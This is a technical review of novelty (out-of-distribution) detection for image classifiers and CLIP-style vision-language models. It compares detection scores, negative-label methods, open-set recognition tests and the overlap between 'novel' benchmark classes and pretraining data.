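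Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 20 detection scores on small image datasets. They compared novel images only with known images that the classifier labelled correctly, so a detector got no credit for rejecting the classifier's mistakes. Scores based on the logits, such as the maximum logit, did best for near novelty on a convolutional network trained from scratch, but no single kind of score did best across the near-novelty tests on a fine-tuned transformer.

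Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict the best scores from the network alone. As a classifier trains, the embeddings of each class tend to shrink towards the class mean, and the means spread out evenly, a pattern called neural collapse. They measured how far this had gone in one convolutional architecture and learned which scores suited which measurements. They then used the resulting rule to shortlist scores for another convolutional architecture, without using any novel images. For near novelty, the best score on the shortlist came about twice as close to the best possible choice as the strongest fixed score. They have not tested the rule on a transformer or a network like DINO.

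### Which embeddings suit a distance-based detector?

Janiak and colleagues looked for a similar way to predict whether the Mahalanobis distance will work on a given embedding, using only known images. Their predictor combines two quantities. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which an image's nearest neighbours spread out. If r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

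$$m=-\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

In a space with many dimensions, most of a point's neighbours within a given radius are almost that far away. The ratios r_j/r_k are then close to 1 and their logarithms are close to 0, so m is large. Janiak and colleagues use 50 neighbours and average m over the dataset.

The other quantity is how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. It is measured by the slope s of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means some directions have very little variance, and small deviations in those directions can dominate the Mahalanobis score.

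Across the networks, lower values of the product m|s| correlated well with fewer missed novelties, though the set of networks was limited. To use this correlation to improve detection, Janiak and colleagues rescaled the length of each embedding without changing its direction, replacing z with z/‖z‖^β, and chose β for each network from the curve of m|s|. The average miss rate fell from 37.2% with the original embeddings to 35.3%. Giving every embedding the same length (β = 1) achieved 36.0%, so choosing β from the curve lowered the miss rate by only another 0.7 percentage points.

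The rule also weakens the idea that a low product causes good detection. Within one network, the rule is to find a turning point in m|s| as β changes, which is often a maximum. A low product may help identify a suitable network, but it does not show how to improve one.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is a simpler correction that works well for broadly pretrained networks that haven't been fine-tuned on ImageNet. It subtracts the distance to the centre of all the known data from the distance to the nearest class. In Janiak and colleagues' tests, it helped these networks most, and some of them matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts. One likely reason is that these networks' embeddings contain much information about a photograph that is unrelated to its class. An unusual background increases both distances, so the subtraction removes some of its effect.

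### Information in earlier layers

Most detectors, including Li and colleagues' oracle, use only the network's last embedding. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier layers contain information that the last one lacks. They passed the features from each layer through the network's own final step, computed a detection score for each layer, and averaged the scores from a few layers. They chose the combination of layers whose scores on unlabelled known images were most concentrated, so they needed no novel images to make the choice.

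A single earlier layer rarely beat the last one, but combining layers sometimes worked much better. With a CLIP network, this raised AUROC from 73.5% to 81.0% on NINCO and from 62.7% to 70.4% on SSB-hard. The miss rate on NINCO fell from about 80% to 67%, which is still far too high for a system that must stop when it meets an unfamiliar input to be safe.

The gains varied greatly between networks. Combining layers made almost no difference for a larger CLIP model and little for transformers trained as ordinary classifiers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that combining layers worked best when they carried different information but mostly agreed on the predicted class. So an earlier layer contains part of the information that seems to be missing in some networks, but in others either the earlier layers have little to add or this simple way of combining them can't extract what they have.

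### When there is only one known class

The results above rely on fairly varied known data. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) tests detectors that have only one known class. It takes each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the known one and uses nearest-neighbour distance to detect either the other nine classes or the most similar class in CIFAR-100. If the known class is cats, for example, cars are easy to detect as novel, while tigers and lions are hard.

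A frozen ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached 91.0% on the other CIFAR-10 classes but only 65.5% on the similar class. The version with a ResNet-50 front end, the kind of network Fort and colleagues used to reach 96%, scored 50.0%, which is chance. The tests differ, but the contrast shows how much Fort and colleagues' result depended on fine-tuning with 100 labelled classes. Those labels provide information about which differences matter, whereas pictures of cats alone don't indicate whether a tiger should count as another cat.

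Mirzae and colleagues created artificial novel examples by training a diffusion model on pictures of the known class and stopping early, so that its pictures came close to the class but were not quite right. They then fine-tuned the pretrained network to tell these pictures from real ones, and again used nearest-neighbour distance to detect novelty. With ViT-B/16, AUROC on the similar class rose from 65.5% to 90.0%. The fine-tuning used no real novel examples, so the pretrained features must have been capable of much better detection than the frozen network achieved.

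The method also worked well on white blood cells, reaching 91.2%, compared with 87.4% for the best earlier method. On factory defects it scored only 86.4%, while PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image instead of the whole, scored 99.6%. An embedding that summarises a whole photograph can easily leave out a scratch, however broad its pretraining.

Detection depends heavily on the quality of the fake images. When Mirzae and colleagues used other image generators on a set of weather photographs, detection was worse than with no fakes, perhaps because the network learned to spot the generator's flaws. Results also depended on when the diffusion model was stopped. If its pictures were too crude, AUROC on the similar class fell to 82.7%, and if they were too realistic, it fell to 68.2%, little better than the frozen network. Mirzae and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when to stop,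 but the best point probably depends on how closely the real novelties will resemble the known class, which a designer usually can't know in advance.

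## How can a CLIP-style model detect novelty from class names alone?

Vision-language models (VLMs) process images and text together. CLIP-style VLMs place both in one space where they can be compared, so a designer can specify the known classes by naming them, without collecting any images. For such a model, the name "cat" can determine whether a tiger counts as a cat, which pictures of cats alone leave open. Detection from class names works well when the novel images look nothing like the known classes. It works much less well for near novelty on ImageNet, and the best recent detectors of this kind no longer rely on names alone.

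### From a list of names to a score

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length (512 numbers in a common version). OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training raised the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowered it between the image and other captions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

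To classify a photograph, a user writes each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's vector. The user can change the list of names without retraining the model. But the procedure always returns a name from the list, so it may label a photograph of a tree as a bird if "tree" is not listed.

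Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this procedure into a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM). Let s_i(x) be the cosine similarity between image x and the sentence for the i-th of K names. The score is

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i\;\frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

This score is the maximum softmax probability with cosines in place of logits. The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences between the names' cosines, and Ming and colleagues mostly set it to 1. A low score suggests that the image is novel, meaning that its class isn't on the list of names. A wolf is novel if the list doesn't include wolves, even if CLIP's training data contained thousands of wolf images.

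Suppose the known classes are dogs, cats, birds and trucks, and the system receives a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a boat. The cosines below are invented but about as large as real ones, which are rarely close to 1.

| | Photo of a dog | Photo of a boat |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| "cat" | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| "bird" | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| "truck" | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| MCM score | 0.269 | 0.255 |

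With four names, the lowest possible score is 0.25, which an image gets if it matches every name equally well. The boat's score is close to that minimum. A threshold of 0.26 would accept the dog and reject the boat.

### Why the softmax helps here

The softmax can discard useful information in an ordinary classifier, which is why Vaze and colleagues preferred the maximum logit. Ming and colleagues argue that CLIP is different because its cosines lie in a narrow band. With many class names, the highest cosine for a known image can be barely larger than the highest for a novel one. The gap between the best match and the rest distinguishes known images more clearly, and the softmax measures that gap. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data, MCM missed 42.7% of novel images, while the highest cosine alone missed 69.1%.

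They also prove that the softmax can't increase the miss rate under certain conditions. The main one is that a novel image matches all the names about equally well, apart from the best match. More precisely, its second-highest cosine, s₂, must exceed the average of all but the highest by less than some δ. The result then holds for any temperature above

$$T=\frac{\lambda\,(K-1)\,(\lambda_0+\delta-s_2)}{K\lambda-1}$$

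where λ is the threshold with the softmax and λ₀ the threshold without it. For a test with 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues estimate these values from plots and get T ≈ 0.65, so the theorem would cover their choice of τ = 1. The margin is thinner than it looks. They put λ at about 0.011, and a value of 0.0105 would give T ≈ 1.25, which the theorem would not cover. The condition is also least plausible for near novelty. An unfamiliar terrier will probably match the names of several known terriers much better than it matches "truck".

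When the novel images were plants, scenes and textures, MCM missed only 0.08% of them if the known classes were models of car and 7.1% if they were 200 species of bird. A larger CLIP model lowered the miss rate for ImageNet from 42.7% to 38.2%. Training a linear classifier on that model's image embeddings again brought higher accuracy but worse detection. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 84.1%, but the classifier's maximum softmax probability missed 53.7% of the novel images.

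Ming and colleagues also built a harder test with ten known ImageNet classes and 20 similar novel ones, such as dogs and wolves. MCM missed 5.0% of the novel images, while the Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from the same image encoder missed 78.3%. This is impressive for a method that uses no training images, but with only ten known classes, the names are far apart. Near novelty is far harder for MCM when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are known.

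### Naming the novel classes too

A year before MCM, Fort and colleagues had tested what happens when CLIP also receives the names of the novel classes. They began with only the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, and detection of CIFAR-10 images reached an AUROC of 69.5%. They then added the ten CIFAR-10 names, applied the softmax to all 110, and used the total probability of the known names as the score:

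$$s(x)=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}}p(c\mid x)$$

AUROC rose to 94.7%, close to the 96% that the same researchers reached by fine-tuning a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. With the two datasets swapped, it rose from 89.2% to 94.7%. For house numbers, adding the word "number" to the CIFAR-100 names raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

The image embeddings were the same with and without the extra names, so CLIP's representation already contained most of what was needed to separate the two datasets. The detector lacked names to compare the novel images with. For instance, a lorry from CIFAR-10 matches "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100 fairly well until the list also includes "truck". This fits the earlier finding that a broad encoder can contain the right features without indicating which ones a detector should use. But the extra names are a form of outlier exposure, so later researchers looked for ways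 to produce such names, or a substitute for them, without knowing the novel classes in advance.

### Generated names, learned negation and distant words

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, generate a new list of names for each image. Their method, ZOC, adds a text generator trained on captioned photographs to CLIP's image encoder. For each new image, ZOC takes the most probable words at each position of the generated description and uses them all as candidate labels. It then applies the softmax to the known names and the candidates together, as Fort and colleagues did, and flags the image as novel if the candidates get a large share of the probability.

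The candidates don't have to include the right name. In one example, the known classes were airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer and dogs, and the image showed a boat. The generator never produced "boat", but its other words matched the image better than the known names did, so the method still flagged it. One weakness is that the generator can produce a synonym of a known class, which would take probability away from the known name when the image is familiar. Ming and colleagues built a stronger version of ZOC that filters out such overlaps, but MCM still beat it on every set of novel images they tested with 20 known classes.

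Another approach uses the known class names to check what an image does not show. Plain CLIP does this poorly. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared pictures of a dog and a cat with sentences about photos with and without each animal, and CLIP failed to match them correctly. CLIPN therefore adds a second text encoder for "no" sentences. This encoder starts as a copy of the original and trains on millions of captioned web images. The words that express the negation are also learned.

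During training, an image of a dog should match "a photo without a cat", which is true though irrelevant, and should not match "a photo without a dog". Let f be the image vector, g the vector of the ordinary sentence for a class and g_no the vector of its "no" sentence. The probability that the image does not show the class is

$$p_{\text{no}}=\frac{e^{f\cdot g_{\text{no}}/\tau}}{e^{f\cdot g/\tau}+e^{f\cdot g_{\text{no}}/\tau}}$$

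CLIPN's simpler decision rule finds the best-matching known class and rejects the image if p_no for that class exceeds one half, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Wang and colleagues report that CLIPN missed at least 11.6 percentage points fewer novel images on ImageNet than seven earlier methods. However, *COOkeD* (2025) left CLIPN out of its comparison of several CLIP-based detectors because its researchers could not reproduce CLIPN's published results. CLIPN may also be poorly suited to near novelty, because its "no" sentences come from the captions of other images in the same training batch. Most of those images show something quite different, so training offers little practice in telling a wolf from a dog.

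NegLabel, a method from 2024, draws its extra names from the dictionary WordNet. It selects thousands of words that are far from the known classes in CLIP's space and uses them as negative labels:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}}e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}}e^{s_c(x)/\tau}+\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{negative}}e^{s_w(x)/\tau}}$$

For ImageNet, NegLabel missed 1.9% of iNaturalist plants, compared with 32.2% for MCM, probably because WordNet contains a great many plant names. NegLabel helps less with near novelty, perhaps because it chooses the words most distant from the known classes. If "dog" is a known class, "wolf" is unlikely to be chosen, so the list has better names for things unlike dogs than for things similar to them.

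### Near novelty in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods add information from images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) sets out the usual definition of a zero-shot detector, which uses no images of the known classes in training or at test time but may train on other data. CLIPN meets this definition, but the method with the best near-novelty results in the comparison below does not.

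*TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 images of each known class and also learns from the test images as they arrive. When an image scores as probably novel, TINS invents a word for it by adjusting an artificial word vector until "a photo of" that word matches the image, while keeping the word away from the average image of each known class. It then adds the word to the negative labels for later images. The table shows the paper's results for near novelty with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO. All four methods use the same medium-sized CLIP model.

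| Method | What it uses besides CLIP and the known names | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | 60.1% | 79.0% |
| NegLabel | WordNet | 75.2% | 69.5% |
| InterNeg | WordNet, known-class images, test images | 82.2% | 65.4% |
| TINS | WordNet, known-class images, test images | 82.7% | 57.9% |

Each extra source of information helped, but TINS still missed more than half of the near-novel images. Some of those misses occurred because SSB-hard contains known objects, but TINS also missed 54.1% of the images in the cleaner NINCO set. Far-novel images were much easier to detect, and TINS missed 13.0% of them.

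CLIP also offers no clear advantage over a conventional classifier on this test. An ImageNet classifier trained with AugMix and using ASH as its detector reached an AUROC of 82.2%, almost the same as TINS. On the old CIFAR test, with CIFAR-100 as the known data, TINS reached 82.3% using thousands of dictionary words and invented words in place of the correct names. Fort and colleagues got a much higher 94.7% from a weaker CLIP model that was given the ten correct names.

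Learning from test images has its own risk. Some images that look novel are unusual examples of known classes, and turning them into negative labels teaches the system to reject images from those classes. In a test on far novelty, a version of TINS without its safeguards missed 44.3% of novel images, compared with 6.7% for the full method and 25.4% for NegLabel, which learns nothing at test time. The risk would probably be greater in deployment, where most flagged images are from known classes.

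A larger model can replace much of what these methods add. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports results for ViT-H, a very large CLIP model, using the maximum logit as the score. With only the known class names, it reached an AUROC of 84.0% on NINCO and missed 58.0% of the novel images. TINS scored 83.9% on the same set with a smaller model. The two papers differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a better representation helps about as much as negative labels, known images and test-time learning combined.

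*COOkeD* reports a wide gap between near- and far-novelty detection performance for every earlier CLIP-based detector it tested. Increasing the number of known ImageNet classes from 200 to 1,000 lowered near-novelty detection by more than ten points on the same novel images. Detection was hardest when the known data were textures, with no earlier detector exceeding an AUROC of 70% on near novelty. In domains like this, where the images are unfamiliar to CLIP, generating extra names brought no gain, and NegLabel often did worse than MCM. *COOkeD* gets more consistent results by combining CLIP with a classifier trained on the known classes, but this requires training data as well as class names.

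To improve the word list, *NegRefine* (2025) uses a language model to filter NegLabel-style negative labels. It tests only on datasets of novel images with little contamination, including NINCO.

*CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) tests two CLIP models trained on medical images and text. MCM reduces the similarities between an image and the known names to one number, but two images can have the same highest similarity and very different similarities to the other names. CLASP instead keeps all the similarities, computed at several layers of the image encoder, adds a compressed image embedding, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from unlabelled known images. On microscope images of tissue, it detected near novelty with an AUROC of 87.5% using one of the models. With the other, the Mahalanobis distance on image embeddings alone did better, so the text didn't help there. The novel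 images in this test also differ partly in how laboratories acquired them, so some of what CLASP detects is covariate shift.

### A finite list is still a closed set

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that a VLM trained on much of the internet still has unknown classes, because it can only choose among the names in its list. This is the same closed-set assumption that limited older classifiers to the classes in their training set, but made at a later stage. If the list leaves out the right name, the model has to give a wrong one, however many pictures of the object it saw in training.

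One test used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six VLM classifiers, including CLIP. Each model classified every image twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed, so every answer in the second round was an error that a good detector should reject. The test needs no separate collection of novel images, so a detector can't succeed by picking up on differences in cameras or image style. It also includes many images that closely resemble a listed class, because removing one breed of dog leaves all the other breeds on the list.

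Miller and colleagues then set a threshold that kept 95% of each model's correct answers from the first run and counted how many errors from the second run also passed. With each model's best score, between 46.2% and 58.4% of the accepted answers were correct. With the raw cosine, this fell to 42.5% for CLIP. With a threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct, the models kept at most 11.1% of their correct answers.

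These percentages depend on the number of novel tests, which was larger than the number of correct answers. The miss rate is independent of that number and can be calculated from the published counts. CLIP gave 31,023 correct answers in the first run. Keeping 95% of them at a precision of 46.2% means accepting about 34,300 of the 50,000 errors, a miss rate of 69%. LanguageBind, the best of the six models, has a miss rate of about 53%. These rates are close to those of CLIP-based detectors on NINCO and SSB-hard, although the novel images come from a completely different source.

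The test is probably a little too harsh, because many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, as Li and colleagues found. An answer counted as an error may correctly name something else in the picture. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes accurate labels. Such images are unlikely to account for most of the accepted errors, but they would prevent even an ideal detector from scoring perfectly.

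Adding more names to cover missing classes can make the model worse. Miller and colleagues added WordNet classes related to the ImageNet ones, though not their closest relatives, and both accuracy and rejection got worse as the list grew. Every additional name gives the model another chance to mislabel something it used to get right. They conclude that listing every noun in the language probably wouldn't work.

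NegLabel also uses a long list of words, and on ImageNet it helps. The difference seems to be which words are added and how they are used. NegLabel picks words far from the known classes and uses them only to compute a score, while Miller and colleagues tested words fairly close to the known classes and let the model choose them as answers. But describing near novelty takes close words, so a designer who wants a name for the unfamiliar terrier has to accept somewhat worse recognition of the familiar ones.

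Miller and colleagues also tried meaningless words, such as "braxl", as labels for "none of these". With 2,500 of them, ImageBind made 22,872 errors in the second run instead of 50,000, but its accuracy in the first run fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. For CLIP, the same number of words removed less than a third of the errors, and precision at 95% recall rose by only 3.6 points. In some models, the words mostly removed errors that already had low confidence, which a threshold would have rejected anyway.

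### Accuracy and rejection in VLMs

Across the six classifiers, the more accurate models were generally better at separating correct answers from errors, in line with the original finding of Vaze and colleagues. Part of this trend comes from the metric Miller and colleagues compare with accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve. It favors more accurate models because they have more correct answers against the same 50,000 errors. Their AUROC figures don't have this bias and show a weaker trend. LanguageBind had the highest accuracy (78.5%) and AUROC (85.4%), but SigLIP and ALIGN had the same AUROC (81.0%) even though SigLIP was about ten points more accurate (75.7% against 65.2%).

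The pattern disappeared for object detectors, which find and label every object in a picture. Miller and colleagues tested seven of them on a set of photographs labelled for 80 kinds of object. For each picture, they removed the names of all its labelled objects from the list given to the detector. The detectors produced between about 20 and 300 wrong detections per picture. When the threshold kept 95% of correct detections, at most 21.9% of all accepted detections were correct. ViLD was the best of the seven at finding and labelling known objects but the worst at separating correct detections from errors.

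Most of these detectors already had a built-in "background" option, which evidently wasn't enough. Adding random vectors as further negative options sometimes removed correct detections as well as errors. With 100 random vectors, the detector Detic made no errors but kept only 371 of its 14,670 correct detections.

### No score works for every set of known classes

Most of the figures for CLIP-based detectors come from ImageNet. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the detector that performs best on ImageNet also performs best on other datasets. They applied seven detectors to CLIP with 17 sets of known classes, including birds, food, satellite images, drawings and handwritten digits. The table gives the miss rate (FPR95) for four of the detectors on six of the sets.

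| Known classes | Maximum logit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| 200 bird species | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| Infographics | 100% | 87% | 81% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 24% | 32% | 0% | 70% |

All seven detectors missed more than 80% of the novel images on at least one set. NegLabel had the lowest maximum miss rate, at 89%. In a separate study, De la Jara and colleagues kept the data fixed and replaced CLIP with two newer vision-language models, which changed the best detector in seven of 13 cases.

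They explain these reversals by distinguishing two signals in the similarities. Let ℓ_c be the similarity between an image and the name of class c. The level is the highest similarity, max ℓ_c, and measures how well the image matches its best name in absolute terms. The sharpness is max ℓ_c minus the average over all the names, so it measures how far the best match stands out from the others. MCM measures almost nothing but sharpness. For K names and a temperature that is large compared with the spread of the similarities,

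$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x)\approx\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_c \ell_c-\operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c\right)$$

The dog in the earlier example had a highest cosine of 0.30 and an average of 0.225. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.075/4 ≈ 0.269, which matches the exact score to three decimals. Now suppose each of the four cosines is 0.10 lower for another image. Its best match is only 0.20, lower than the boat's 0.24, but its MCM score is still 0.269 because the softmax depends only on the differences between cosines, as it does with logits.

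This explains much of the table. ImageNet has 1,000 names, and a known image usually matches one of them clearly better than the rest, so sharpness works fairly well. Bird photographs match bird names strongly and other pictures don't, so the level separates the two almost perfectly, but MCM discards it. Ming and colleagues' own results already contained a mild version of this reversal. With cat and dog breeds as the known classes, the highest cosine alone missed 0.14% of novel images, while MCM missed 1.70%. Satellite images don't match any name sharply, even the correct one, so MCM does little better than chance on them.

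For most of the 17 sets, including the birds, the novel images came from the same pool of pictures assembled to test ImageNet classifiers. Most of those pictures look nothing like a bird, so the 2% for birds is not evidence that CLIP can recognise a 201st species. De la Jara and colleagues also did not remove every picture whose category overlapped with the known ones. Their results are good evidence that detector rankings don't transfer between domains, but we can learn little about near novelty from the low numbers.

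NegLabel depends on a third kind of information, the coverage of its word list. Compared with MCM, it lowered the miss rate by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. De la Jara and colleagues found that the words NegLabel chose for ImageNet overlapped by about 90% with those it chose for other datasets. WordNet has suitable names for the kinds of objects in ImageNet tests, but far fewer that help separate digits from other images. CLIP's weakness with digits may also contribute. It labelled only 38% of them correctly from their names, and an image that matches its own name poorly can easily match one of several thousand others better.

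Their remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard, ranks each image's original score, level and sharpness against those of 1,000 unlabelled known images and uses the lowest of the three ranks as the new score. An image that looks unusual in any one respect therefore gets a low score. This cut MCM's miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5% and NegLabel's from 56.4% to 29.2%, averaged over three groups of datasets. On ImageNet, MCM's miss rate fell less, from 60.0% to 53.9%. When De la Jara and colleagues applied the same settings to SigLIP2, a newer VLM, the guard made MCM worse on both ImageNet tests.

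The guard also needs images of the known classes, as TINS and CLASP do. With only the class names, a designer can compute any of these scores but cannot tell whether level, sharpness or a list of dictionary words suits the task, or even set a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs.

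## Were the "novel" classes really new to the pretrained model?

A class is new to a task if the list of known classes leaves it out, but it is new to the model only if it was also missing from the pretraining data. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals, which look very similar. ImageNet-21k, the larger collection on which many networks are pretrained, does have a fur seal class. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then trained on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes has therefore already been trained on labelled fur seals, although they would count as novel in a benchmark.

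Such a network may still fail to reject them. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested combined a vision transformer of this kind with the Mahalanobis distance, and it accepted 98% of their photographs of Galápagos fur seals as known. A transformer that still classified images into all the ImageNet-21k categories labelled 92% of the photographs as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. So the photographs contain enough information to tell the animals apart, and a similar network had learned to do so in pretraining.

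A system that must stop in unforeseen conditions will probably encounter both kinds of novelty. The office pet that surprises the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is new to the robot's task, but a broadly pretrained model would have learned a lot about pets from pictures on the internet. Many things that designers overlook are probably like this. But the robot could also encounter a product that went on sale after the model was trained, or receive images from a sensor that is failing in an unusual way. Good results on a benchmark of familiar objects are weak evidence that it would detect either of these.

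### Checking the label set

Benchmark designers have mostly tried to ensure that their test classes are new to the task, which is already difficult. Bitterwolf and colleagues found two ways in which known classes get into supposedly novel images. Sometimes a whole category overlaps with a known class, as "hayfield" does with "hay" and "organ pipe" with "organ". In other cases, a known object appears in the picture, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

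They found known objects in 59.5% of the images they sampled from Places, a dataset of scenes, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a dataset of plants, animals and fungi. The figure was 38.2% for the ImageNet categories that Galil and colleagues used to test 525 classifiers. Classifiers get a lower detection score for recognising the known objects in such images, so the correlation of 0.65 that Galil and colleagues found between accuracy and detection may be too low.

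Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered a vision transformer's miss rate by 25.6 percentage points with the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. Contamination had therefore made the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance look smaller than it was.

To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues took candidate classes from existing collections and photo websites, then checked each one against dictionary definitions and biological classifications. They excluded Sumatran orangutans, for instance, because one of the known class's names is "orangutan". They then inspected every image themselves, with the five known classes that a vision transformer ranked as most likely displayed beside it, since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind. They discarded an image if a known object was even partly visible or if they were unsure. They didn't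 filter the images automatically because a good enough filter would already have solved the problem that the dataset is meant to pose.

This procedure makes it very likely that NINCO's classes are new to the task, but some of them are in ImageNet-21k. The overlap is greater in the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, because Vaze and colleagues drew all of its unseen categories from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k. Overlap may help explain why a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k departed from their trend. It may not be the whole reason, since an MLP-Mixer in the same comparison was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and they did not single it out as an exception.

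For CLIP-style models, researchers often can't check the overlap between "novel" classes and pretraining data, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training images. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this "leakage of OOD information" can inflate scores. For example, a detector with "no" sentences might reject an object because it learned about that object in pretraining, which wouldn't show how it would treat objects absent from pretraining. The survey recommends testing on specialised images such as pathology slides and satellite pictures.

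### Does overlap account for the gains?

Results from Bitterwolf and colleagues also allow a rough test of how much overlap matters. They divided NINCO's 64 classes into those that belong to an ImageNet-21k class and those that don't. They tested seven of their network designs both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table shows the average miss rate (FPR95) over these seven, calculated from their figures.

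| Detection score | Novel classes | ImageNet-1K only | With ImageNet-21k pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | In ImageNet-21k | 68.9% | 55.0% |
| Maximum softmax | Not in ImageNet-21k | 72.5% | 65.4% |
| Mahalanobis | In ImageNet-21k | 67.8% | 54.3% |
| Mahalanobis | Not in ImageNet-21k | 61.7% | 40.4% |

With the softmax score, pretraining helped about twice as much on classes it had covered as on classes it hadn't, and it helped more on covered classes for all seven designs. With the Mahalanobis distance, it helped more on classes it hadn't covered for every design except the vision transformer. So overlap may inflate some of the reported gains for softmax scores, but it probably doesn't explain the larger gains from Mahalanobis scores.

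Bitterwolf and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because one group has 55 classes and the other only nine, and the groups differ in difficulty. They saw no substantial difference in how pretraining affected the two groups. A class outside ImageNet-21k may also have closely related classes inside it, so these results can't show how a network handles something unlike anything in its pretraining.

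An older experiment in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) fits the softmax results. It used the Tiny ImageNet classes as the known data, and one of its eight sets of novel images came from the larger ImageNet collection with all the ImageNet-1K classes removed. Pretraining did not help on that set, where the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability went from 72.7% to 71.7%. The average over all the sets rose from 71.8% to 73.9%, mostly because of a large improvement on random noise.

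In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, though, adding 80 training classes improved detection of classes that neither of their networks had seen. But CIFAR-100 groups related classes in fives, so the 80 extra classes probably included close relatives of the novel ones.

### When familiar classes are harder to detect

Overlap can also coincide with much worse detection. In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested networks on classes that had appeared in the networks' pretraining data. The main networks were all pretrained on ImageNet-1K, some with labels and some without. Miyai and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new final layer on the known classes, which came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, or a collection of everyday objects or food.

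The familiar novelties were ImageNet photographs from 20 or 30 classes outside the task. The networks had trained on other photographs of the same classes, but not on these. For comparison, Miyai and colleagues used low-resolution images that looked quite unlike the pretraining data. The table shows results with CIFAR-100 as the known data and the maximum softmax probability as the score.

| Network | Labels in pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-10 images | AUROC, 30 ImageNet classes |
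|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | No | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | No | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S | Yes | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | No | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S, DINO | No | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

The six networks were about equally good at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but on the familiar ImageNet classes, the worst three were close to chance. Accuracy did not predict detection performance. iBOT was the most accurate network in the table but scored 34 points below the label-trained transformer. Changing the scoring method often didn't help. With the maximum logit, MoCo v2 fell to 35.8%, meaning it usually gave novel images higher familiarity scores than known ones.

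Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how each kind of pretraining arranges the embeddings. Training with labels pulls all the images of a class close together. A class outside the task then forms a tight cluster, which is likely to lie away from the regions that the new final layer confidently assigns to known classes. Training without labels doesn't pull a class's images together, so they scatter, and some land inside those regions. Miyai and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing but did not map the actual regions. The explanation is still plausible and would also account for the softmax results on NINCO, where pretraining with labels helped most on the classes it had covered.

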